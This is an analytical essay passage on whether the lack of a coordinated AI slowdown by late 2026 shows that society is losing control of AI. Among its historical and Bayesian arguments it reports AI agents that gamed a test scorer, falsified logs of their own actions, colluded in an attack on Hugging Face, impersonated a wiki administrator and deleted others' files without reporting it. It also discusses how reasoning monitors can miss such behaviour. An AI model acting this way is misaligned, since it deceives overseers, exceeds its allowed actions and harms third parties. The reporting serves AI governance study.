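That is a fair correction, but a technology can go undeveloped for reasons unrelated to anyone's ability to restrain it. Maas's own examples include mechanised sawmills in England, which inventors and investors left alone for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A mistake like that isn't evidence that people can hold back a technology on purpose. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis, so it's hard to know how many are like the sawmills rather than the death dust.

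In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues more broadly that slowing a technology is ordinary and that economic forces are weaker than people think. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, such as nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Even without an explicit agreement, countries have barely pursued the genetic editing of humans, though it might make them more competitive. Grace also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

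If Grace is right, the history of treaties makes restraint look slower and rarer than it is. But in several of these cases someone already had the power to say no. A company must get permission before it tests a vaccine on people, whereas it can generally train a frontier model unless somebody intervenes. Creating a regulator probably takes much longer than getting an existing one to refuse.

Maas also warns against extending the optimism to AI. The Verfassungsblog essay names three features that seem to have helped past restraint: distant and uncertain benefits with no profits along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI had little of any of these in 2022. The first two are still missing, because several companies compete and each sells its current model while building the next. Public aversion may have grown, given how many Americans say AI is developing too quickly.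 An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) still thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

### A decade for institutions, months for AI

But AI may advance too quickly for institutions to respond at their usual pace. Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He says AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. In June 2026, he thought one or two more years of progress at the usual rate would probably be enough to reach that level.

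That forecast can be compared with the historical lags. The table below measures each lag from the first formal proposal for the rule, which makes institutions look faster than measuring from the first warning would. It then applies the same lag to AI, starting from July 2026.

| Case | Rule proposed | Rule agreed | Lag in years | The same lag from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | 1976 | 2 | 2028 |
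| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1972 | 4 | 2030 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1983 | 1987 | 4 | 2030 |
| Nuclear testing | 1954 | 1963 | 9 | 2035 |

Amodei's "year or two" ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Even at the biologists' pace, a rule would barely be ready by then, and at any slower pace it would be late. In September, Amodei warned that rogue agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which would leave even less time.

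These are forecasts from someone who sells the technology, and they could easily be wrong. If the dangerous systems are ten years away, the pace of the ozone negotiations would be quick enough. That pace worked for the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly and the layer could begin to recover once countries cut production. An agreement is quick enough if it takes effect before the danger becomes irreversible.

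Suppose a town's fire brigade takes 12 minutes to reach any house. When houses took half an hour to burn down, everyone was happy with that. Then builders switch to a material that makes houses burn down in 6 minutes. The brigade is as fast as before, but now it always arrives too late. Five minutes into a fire, a neighbour says it's too early to conclude that the brigade has failed. That is still true a minute later, when the house has burned down, because the brigade isn't due for another six minutes.

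The view that it is too early to draw the conclusion has the same problem. If agreements normally take four years and AI gets out of control in two, the lack of an agreement won't be unusual until it is too late to do anything about it.

A measure can also stop being premature very quickly. In June Amodei wrote that AI might soon call for more aggressive rules than the testing regime he was proposing, but that we shouldn't "get ahead of ourselves". By September he wanted limits on the rate of progress. The US government spent about the same length of time, three months, studying Nehru's proposal before Dulles recommended against it.

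Temporary restraint could give institutions more time, as it did between 1958 and 1961, but so far it hasn't given them much. Amodei has proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that if this began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the leading developer kept it up throughout. Holding back one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, would delay dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures come from a very uncertain forecasting model, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is a little too low. Even a delay ten times as long,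 about a month, wouldn't help much with a treaty that takes four years.

### Does stopping get harder?

Waiting may also make an eventual slowdown harder. The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that people can't foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and by the time the effects are visible, it is hard to change. *Policy on the AI Exponential* uses the first half of the dilemma to explain why early AI laws might have missed their target. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, emphasises the second half, that control is costly and difficult by the time the harms are apparent.

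Krueger lists money, data centres and dependence among the things that accumulate. Each makes stopping harder in a different way. A richer company can spend more on lobbying, and its shareholders have more to lose. More chips in more places mean more sites for inspectors to visit. Dependence may be the most serious. A hospital that started using AI last month to schedule operations can go back to its old system. After five years, the staff who knew the old system have left, and the hospital would have to cancel operations while it trained new staff. A slowdown in training wouldn't switch off the AI that the hospital already uses, but the hospital might still oppose a slowdown because it would be counting on improvements.

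Knowledge also accumulates, mostly inside the companies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's more recent book on global AI governance, observes that states still have formidable powers to coerce and regulate. However, frontier AI companies increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise that effective governance depends on. A government could order a company to slow down and then find that only the company's staff can tell whether it has obeyed. Embedded evaluators would help if they stay independent.

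But stopping can also become easier over time. With the ozone layer, the evidence got stronger and chemical companies developed substitutes, so a ban that looked expensive in 1974 was much more acceptable by 1987. AI has no obvious substitute, but the evidence has grown and has already changed minds. The Hugging Face incident did more to make Amodei favour a slowdown than three years of open letters. More people might also support one as AI takes over jobs like theirs. So stopping probably means giving up more as time passes, but people are probably also becoming more willing to do it, and nobody has measured which is increasing faster.

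Grace describes a tendency to treat any pressure as infinitely strong, so that people who can't stall AI forever talk as if they can't stall it at all. It would be a similar mistake to read "harder every day" as "impossible by next year." If waiting a year makes a slowdown 20 percent harder, that is a good reason to hurry, but it is weak evidence that control is already gone.

### What remains of the too-early reading

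The reply mainly weakens the reassurance that people take from the view that it is too early to draw the conclusion. Governments might be working as well as they did in 1963 or 1987 and still lose control of AI, because they now have to act faster. Someone who accepts Russell's argument that time is running out can agree with every lag in the tables and be more worried as a result.

The reading is partly right about the evidence. No international agreement in the tables came within three years of a proposal, let alone within five months. We would therefore expect no treaty by December 2026 whether institutions were healthy or failing, so the lack of one is weak evidence that they are failing.

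But this defence covers only steps that normally take years, and making an offer doesn't. Nehru made one in a day. The US government took less than five months to study the idea and turn it down, and five countries were negotiating within about a year. Biologists used a single published letter to ask one another to stop certain experiments, before any agency had written a rule. Judging by those cases, it's too early to expect a treaty on AI, but not too early to expect someone able to slow down to have offered rivals specific terms. By early December 2026, neither Washington nor any frontier company had publicly done so.

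## Could the world fail to slow AI down and still keep control of it?

Even if nobody ever offers rivals specific terms for a slowdown, and companies keep advancing frontier AI as fast as they can, people might still keep control of the systems those companies build. Governments can likewise require cars to have brakes without deciding how often car makers release new models.

### AI as a normal technology

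The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known defenders of this possibility. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

One reason is that real-world conditions already slow AI down. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how a travel-booking agent has to fail in real use before its makers can fix it, and customers may not want to use it while it still makes those mistakes. If people come to trust AI only one use at a time, it will spread more slowly even without a treaty.

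*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, since effects that build slowly can still end up larger than those of any earlier technology.

The events of the summer then led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. The first concession matters most here because customers' caution can't slow down an agent that hasn't been released, and OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

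They still hold the main claim, though. They hope to rely on "AI control", which means security measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, that are supposed to work even when an agent would misbehave if it could. They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they are cautiously optimistic that better methods can keep up with better models. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more research on control, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and standards that make companies adopt those tools. They describe such standards as a way to pace the frontier, so they are closer to Amodei than their slogan suggests.

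They also think the summer's events support their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that problems appear early, while they are still small. People noticed the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely.

All of this depends on someone paying for control measures each time the models improve. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and they describe AI companies as having a "move fast and break things" attitude.

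### A race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can supply some of that investment. He calls this the "Race to the Top", which he explains in his November essay. When a company adopts a responsible practice, some engineers join because of it. He asks engineers who join Anthropic for this reason to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

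Embedded evaluators may be an example, since OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit them. (Both companies were also under pressure from the summer's incidents, so recruits and customers can't take all the credit.)

The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can ask whether a company has outside evaluators. It's much harder to ask whether anyone switched on the monitors for a particular internal test, and companies don't lose recruits to rivals over that kind of lapse.

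A company that leads can do more to raise other companies' standards, but Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the field. He accepts that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He now wants to slow down, so even the main advocate of the race to the top doesn't think it is enough at the current speed.

### Oversight without a slower pace

Anna August, who audits AI systems for a living, assumes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that a pause probably won't come. August proposes three legal requirements that would apply however fast AI develops. Companies would have to register frontier models before deploying them, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their released products.

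One of August's own audits shows what the reports are for. A university's AI agent, which answered questions about things like the academic calendar, had started opening students' personal records, though it did nothing further with them. The engineers fixed the problem and kept no official record, since no rule required one. The European Union's AI Act wouldn't have required one either, because its reporting duties cover only high-risk systems, don't apply until December 2027, and leave out near misses.

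METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants outsiders to investigate serious incidents in more depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these investigators would find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether a particular training run caused the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

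The pace of releases matters here because an investigation can take longer than the gap between models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a three-month investigation of the first model would have ended after the second was already in use. Its findings could still help, because related models often share flaws. But a government would have to either stay one model behind or slow the company down by making it wait for the result.

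### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident is the best-documented case of a frontier company losing control of its systems. Much of the detail comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigators, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could redact non-public information.

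OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They mainly tried to fool the test's automatic scorer, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

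The agents seem to have been trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to get the answers, which they could already work out. They did this because they expected the scorer to check how each agent had got its answer. OpenAI never ran that check, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

People who think control is declining can point to several findings in the METR account. Some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results would help other agents. In their written reasoning, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they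 checked. People also read these records, although the agents were trying to fool only the scorer.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and impersonated an administrator there. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan report that most security specialists interpret the summer's events differently, as a case of companies skipping basic precautions. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning and alert staff to trouble, but MINT Research notes that they weren't running during these tests. OpenAI says that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if they had been on.

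Techdirt takes the researchers' worries seriously but objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides the issues that matter. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, with Nobel Suhendra, 2026) goes further, arguing that the incidents show the limits of AI's intelligence and not a rebellion. According to the essay, a truly general intelligence would step back from an absurd instruction and question it, while today's models can only continue the story they are in. The essay may be right, but Hugging Face's servers were compromised either way. Its argument also doesn't easily explain why agents wrote that the attack was unethical and then joined it.

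The engineering reading better explains the July attack. OpenAI had a monitoring tool that would probably have given it time to stop the attack, but it wasn't using it. However, the tool works only while a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The reasoning was revealing in July, when the agents tampered with records of their actions but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a newsletter from September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, warns that models' reasoning is quickly becoming less revealing. If he is right, monitoring will help less next year than it would have in July.

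### Does competition shorten safety testing?

If the monitors were off because of racing, an engineering failure would also be a sign that competition weakens control. They may have been off because of haste, but it may also have been a simple mistake.

The most direct evidence about testing dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its latest models, where they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they'd had six months. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both could be true, since a faster test isn't necessarily a worse one. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without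 comparable safeguards. The policy set conditions for doing this, including a public announcement, but it still allowed OpenAI's standards to depend on those of its rivals.

However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September with rivals close behind. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace" until companies have shared safety standards.

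A failure at the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to blame on competition, because the institute is a government body with nothing to sell. During its security tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a real maintainer to approve it. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that models from both companies took unauthorised actions there. Competing companies built the models but didn't set up the institute's containment, so some of the difficulty of containing AI would probably remain if everyone slowed down.

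Competition has probably shortened some safety tests. Nobody has shown how much danger that added. To find out, someone would have to compare the problems a company caught and missed when it had more time to test with those it caught and missed when it had less.

### Same race, very different cheating rates

The rival companies' models also behave very differently. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

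| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

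The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. These companies are all in the same race, so the race alone can't determine how much a model cheats. Some of the most capable models also have the lowest rates, which suggests that control doesn't have to get worse as capability grows. Rates can also differ widely within one company. Google DeepMind's Hydrogen and Neon came out six days apart, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. That suggests the rate depends heavily on how a company trains each model, which the company can change without anyone else's agreement.

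One careful company doesn't protect people from the others. A business that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a day as tempting as those in Gray Swan's test could expect about 80 cases of cheating a day with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 6,280 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and nothing stops it from buying Gemini. The four models in the test that anyone can download had cheating rates between 16.6 and 44.1 percent, and their developers can't recall them.

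The figures are also rough. The test has only 25 scenarios, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Faisal points out that Gray Swan funds its own public tests but sells private ones to AI developers. A low score on ordinary tasks may not carry over to harder ones. In July the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

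OpenAI had the worst incident of July and the lowest cheating rate in December. The company may have fixed much of the problem in four months without any coordinated slowdown, though it did pause some of its own training twice. Its newer models may also be better at recognising a test, and Gray Swan's numbers can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Would a pause backfire?

A slowdown wouldn't guarantee control. The July agents ran on models that OpenAI had already built, so a ban at the start of July on training new models wouldn't have stopped them.

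In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably make things worse. Safety researchers need capable models to study, Belrose wrote, and before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 they had mostly produced theory, much of it misleading. A pause would return them to that kind of work. If only some countries paused, development would also move to the others.

Belrose also expected trouble when a pause ended. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, companies held at today's level by a two-year pause could train with four times as much when it ends. Two years of progress could then arrive in one jump, leaving little time to notice problems.

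Belrose was even more worried about a worldwide pause that worked, because enforcing it would very likely take a global authority powerful enough to become a tyranny. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if the effort succeeded, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at only 1 or 2 percent. On those estimates, a successful pause would create far more risk than it removed. For someone who accepted the 30 percent figure and thought the two outcomes equally bad, a pause would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than 30 percentage points. Even Hubinger's estimate that the risk is more than 10 percent wouldn't necessarily justify a pause on those terms.

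Critics answered that the proposed pause was a stopgap until international rules could separate safe systems from dangerous ones, and that nobody was proposing to remove every limit afterward. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't make the rules arrive, which is a fair point after three years without them. The critics had the stronger argument about tyranny. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on inspectors and national governments, and it has limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well without a world government. AI might be harder to police, but a 30 percent chance of tyranny looks too high for a treaty of that sort.

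They also disagreed about how well safety research was going. Belrose considered it real progress that companies had trained unruly language models to be helpful and harmless. Some critics thought the training had only taught the models to play a nicer character.

The claim that researchers need something to study was strong in 2023, and Amodei says much the same about that year, but more capable models have since weakened it. The Hugging Face investigators alone had more than a thousand transcripts of serious misbehaviour, and researchers could spend a long time studying the models that produced them. A pause today wouldn't limit researchers to theory, though some problems may appear only in stronger models.

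The evidence for Belrose's optimism about training is mixed. Hundreds of agents from a leading company joined an attack they had described as unethical, which is roughly what the critics feared. Gray Swan's lowest rates suggest that training can also produce models that rarely cheat, at least on ordinary tasks.

The worry that AI capabilities would jump when a pause ended has grown since 2023. People did most AI research then, so a company coming out of a pause would have had more chips but the same staff. AI systems now do part of that research. If a pause covered only the largest training runs, companies could use their existing models to search for better methods during the pause, then apply all of those methods the day it ended. To prevent such a jump, a slowdown would have to cover that research too, or lift its limits in steps.

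The table gives one plausible path to each combination of pace and control.

| | People keep control of systems | People lose control of systems |
|---|---|---|
| **No slowdown** | Companies run monitors on every internal test, auditors check that they do, and customers drop models that cheat. Control methods improve as fast as the models. | Models' written reasoning stops revealing what they are doing. A company that is behind skips some tests to catch up, and its agents spread beyond its systems before anyone notices. |
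| **Slowdown** | Rivals agree on limits that cover AI research as well as training. They use the time to fix problems like July's, and raise the limits in steps as outside tests go well. | The limits cover only new training. Agents already in use escape, or the limits end all at once and much stronger models arrive before anyone has learned to control them. |

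## How strongly does the failure count as evidence?

The lack of a slowdown can be evidence that people are losing control of AI, but it can't prove it, because they could keep control without a slowdown or lose it despite one. Some arithmetic helps show how strong that evidence is.

Suppose you email a friend to ask for help moving house, hear nothing back, and start to wonder whether your friend has lost access to the account. Ten minutes of silence is almost no evidence of that, and three weeks is stronger evidence unless this friend usually takes a month to reply or your message sat in the outbox until this morning. Your friend may also have read the email and not want to help.

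Philosophers call the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio Bayesian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that Bayes' theorem connects the likelihoods to the support each hypothesis gets. Your degree of belief in a hypothesis before the evidence is the prior, and your degree of belief afterwards is the posterior (Easwaran 2011, *Bayesianism II*). Evidence confirms the hypothesis if the posterior is higher than the prior.

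The evidence here is an absence, since no coordinated AI slowdown happened. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes the view that failing to find evidence of something counts against it when you strongly expected to find some. Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on absences even without that expectation, and thinks they are right to, because an absence gives them a way to investigate the other assumptions connected with their hypothesis. With AI, the assumptions to investigate are about when people seriously asked for a slowdown and how long a society in control would take to arrange one.

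### A worked example

All the input numbers in this example are illustrative. We start with a 30 percent probability that society is losing control of the pace of AI and a 70 percent probability that it retains control. We then observe that no rival companies or countries had agreed to slow down together by early December 2026.

If society is losing control of the pace, let the chance of this observation be 0.99. The remaining 0.01 allows for a lucky agreement.

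Assume that if society retains control, the chance that it still has no agreement *t* years after the request is 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median delay before an agreement. After *m* years, half of all societies in control would still have no agreement, and after 2*m* years a quarter would.

Suppose the clock started with the open letter of March 2023, so that *t* = 3.71, and that the median delay is 2 years.

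1. If society retains control, the chance of no slowdown so far is 2^(−3.71/2), or about 0.276.
2. Multiply each prior by its chance. Losing control gets 0.30 × 0.99 = 0.297, and retaining it gets 0.70 × 0.276 = 0.193.
3. Divide the first result by the total. 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.193) is about 0.61, so belief that society is losing control rises from 30 to 61 percent.

The table repeats these steps for other delays, and for a clock that started with the employees' statement of July 2026 (*t* = 0.36).

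| Clock starts | Median delay | Chance of no slowdown if society retains control | Likelihood ratio | Belief that society is losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10 years | 0.77 | 1.28 | 35% |
| March 2023 | 4 years | 0.53 | 1.88 | 45% |
| March 2023 | 2 years | 0.28 | 3.58 | 61% |
| July 2026 | 10 years | 0.98 | 1.02 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 4 years | 0.94 | 1.05 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 2 years | 0.88 | 1.12 | 32% |

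So two people can start with the same belief, look at the same failure to coordinate a slowdown, and end up at 30 and 61 percent. They differ because of when they start counting the time and how fast they think a society in control should act. The 0.99 matters much less, since lowering it to 0.9 would only change the 61 percent to 58.

Both important inputs are hard to settle. The 2023 letter's signatories support the earlier clock, since they included more than 2,000 industry leaders and more than 3,000 experts, according to its authors in The Hill. Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 supports the later one. Someone who finds the two clocks equally plausible should average the chances in the third column. With a 2-year delay, the average is 0.58, which gives a belief of 42 percent.

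The 4-year delay is the median of the four historical cases in the section on whether it is too early. Those cases all ended in a rule, so the true delay is probably longer. Krueger's general pessimism also suggests a longer delay. A comment on *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* quotes the view that coordination failures are already rampant. If they are, a slowdown would have been hard to arrange even if nobody had lost any control, so the failure to get one is weaker evidence of lost control.

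The formula also gives an agreement the same chance in every month until one is reached. Real negotiations start slowly, so even the tiny increases in the July rows are probably too big.

The evidence will get stronger if nothing happens. With the July clock and a 2-year delay, belief would reach 50 percent in about January 2029, which is after mid-2028, the date by which Amodei thought AI would probably amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anyone who plans to wait until this evidence is convincing may therefore wait too long.

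No government or frontier company has publicly offered its rivals specific terms for a slowdown. Over a short period, this can be better evidence than the lack of a treaty, because an offer takes much less time to make. Suppose the median delay before a first offer is 6 months in a society that retains control. The chance of no offer since July is then 0.61. There might also be offers in a society that is losing control, though they wouldn't succeed, so suppose its chance of no offer is 0.8. Belief that humanity is losing control then rises from 30 to 36 percent, which is a larger increase than in any of the July rows in the table, but still small.

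### If they don't want to slow down

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that companies and governments can slow AI down but prefer not to. That currently appears to be true of the Trump administration.

David Sacks proposed this explanation before the companies had failed to coordinate a slowdown. On 12 September, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours of its publication. Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated.

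To include this possibility, split the 70 percent equally between a society that retains control and wants a slowdown and one that retains control and doesn't. Unwilling parties are about as unlikely to agree as helpless ones, so give them 0.99 too. With the clock starting in March 2023 and a 2-year delay, the result is:

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of no slowdown | Product | Belief after |
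|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society is losing control of the pace | 30% | 0.99 | 0.297 | 40% |
| Society retains control and wants a slowdown | 35% | 0.28 | 0.097 | 13% |
| Society retains control and doesn't want one | 35% | 0.99 | 0.347 | 47% |

Adding unwillingness as a third hypothesis lowers the probability of lost control from 61 percent to 40, and unwillingness is now the most likely explanation. The ratio of lost control to unwillingness stays at 30 to 35 however many years pass without a slowdown, because the absence of a slowdown is equally likely under both. Even if it completely ruled out a society that wants a slowdown and can arrange one, the probability of lost control would rise only to 30/65, or about 46 percent. With only two hypotheses, it would have kept rising towards 100 percent.

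The equal split is arbitrary. If you instead start with 50 percent for unwillingness, 30 percent for lost control, and 20 percent for a society that is willing and able, the failure raises the probability of lost control only to 35 percent.

These hypotheses overlap, since Washington's unwillingness is a large part of why the companies can't coordinate. Anyone using the table therefore has to decide whose control they mean. Washington's refusal to help belongs in the first row if they mean the companies' control, and in the third if they mean society's control, exercised through its government.

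### Counting the same event twice

People who think humanity is losing control of AI often list several reasons together: agents broke into Hugging Face, the people who build AI called for a slowdown, and no slowdown came. Treating these as three separate pieces of evidence can overstate their combined weight. Suppose each is twice as likely if society is losing control as if it isn't. Multiplying the three ratios gives 8, which raises the probability that society is losing control from 30 to 77 percent.

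But the break-in was one of the reasons for the calls. Amodei gives it as one of two things that changed his mind. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that until the break-in he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down, partly because it would have been premature. If people would have reacted to the break-in with alarm whether or not society was losing control, then once you have counted the break-in, their alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no further evidence.

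The endorsements of 12 September aren't independent of one another either. Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all responding to the same essay, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separately formed opinions would be. It does show that they were prepared to agree in public, which helps in judging whether their companies are willing to slow down.

The correct method is to ask how likely each new item was, given everything already counted. The break-in keeps its ratio of 2, the calls get a ratio of 1, and the missing slowdown gets 1.12, from the row for July 2026 with a 2-year delay. Multiplying these gives 2.24, which raises belief to 49 percent instead of 77.

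This method sometimes makes the evidence stronger. A society in control should move faster after a frightening incident, so perhaps the median delay after July should be 1 year. The ratio for the absence of a slowdown is then 1.27, and belief that humanity is losing control rises to 52 percent.

Even the ratio of 2 for the break-in is on the high side. The agents' escape shows that OpenAI failed to control its systems, but the hypothesis is about control over the pace of AI development. The break-in is evidence for that only if OpenAI left its monitors off because it was racing, which nobody has shown.

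### A slowdown would have had to count too

If the lack of a slowdown is evidence that society is losing control, then a slowdown would have been evidence that it isn't. The prior probability that society is losing control is an average of the probabilities you would hold after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if the prior is 30 percent and one of those probabilities is above it, the other must be below it.

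In the first worked example, the chance of a slowdown by December was 0.01 if society was losing control and 0.724 if it wasn't. If a slowdown had happened, the estimated probability that society was losing control would have fallen from 30 percent to less than 1 percent.

Some people would not have accepted a slowdown as evidence that humanity was in control. They might have said that the companies only wanted to keep out competitors, or that the slowdown was too weak to matter. They can argue this, but it also makes the failure weaker evidence, and no evidence at all if a slowdown wouldn't have changed their minds. If you think a society that is losing control would still have a 30 percent chance of producing some sort of slowdown, then a slowdown would have lowered your belief that humanity is losing control to 15 percent, and its absence should raise that belief to 52 percent instead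 of 61.

It helps to decide in advance what would count as a slowdown. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop, and had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h. After Amodei's second essay described Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, Häggström thought 85 was closer. If AI reaches a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to at most 84 days.

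Lifland also sets a high standard, believing that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. These may be the right standards for safety. But even a society in full control would take longer to meet a stricter standard, so failing to meet it by December 2026 is weaker evidence that humanity is losing control.

The steps that companies took alone should also count as evidence, against lost control. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Russell expects investors to force out a chief executive who holds back, but Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading after a short delay can't refute Russell, but people would surely have cited an 8 percent fall as evidence of lost control. The same reasoning applies to Sacks's dare. If doing nothing would have shown that the companies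 were insincere, then OpenAI's training pause two weeks later is some evidence that they were sincere.

What went badly also counts as evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR used internal data from mid-August to late October, and Amodei called for a slowdown in the middle of that period. The data end before the pretraining delay, so they can't show whether the delay made any difference.

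### Where the calculation matters

How much any of this matters depends on which version of the claim someone is making.

Krueger comes close to saying that being unable to slow down is itself a loss of control. On that view, the dispute is over whether companies and governments really are unable to slow down. The lack of a slowdown can't settle this by itself, because it would also be expected if they were able but unwilling.

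Another version of the claim is that the failure will help cause a loss of control later, just as skipping a measles vaccine makes you more likely to catch measles but isn't a symptom of it. Someone who holds this view needs to know how much time is left and how much a slowdown would add, and the likelihood ratio doesn't measure either.

The calculation matters for the version of the argument in which the failure is a symptom of weak institutions, because there people have to infer something they can't see from the failure, which they can see. Even then, it covers only control of the pace. Suppose the chance of losing control of AI systems is 40 percent if society is losing control of the pace and 20 percent if it isn't. Then the largest increase in the first table, from 30 to 61 percent, would raise the chance of losing control of the systems only from 26 to 32 percent.

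## Which observations would tell the two readings apart?

The most useful observations come from cases where someone wants a slowdown and tries to get one. Another year without an agreement would do little to tell the two readings apart, because unwillingness and lost control would explain it equally well.

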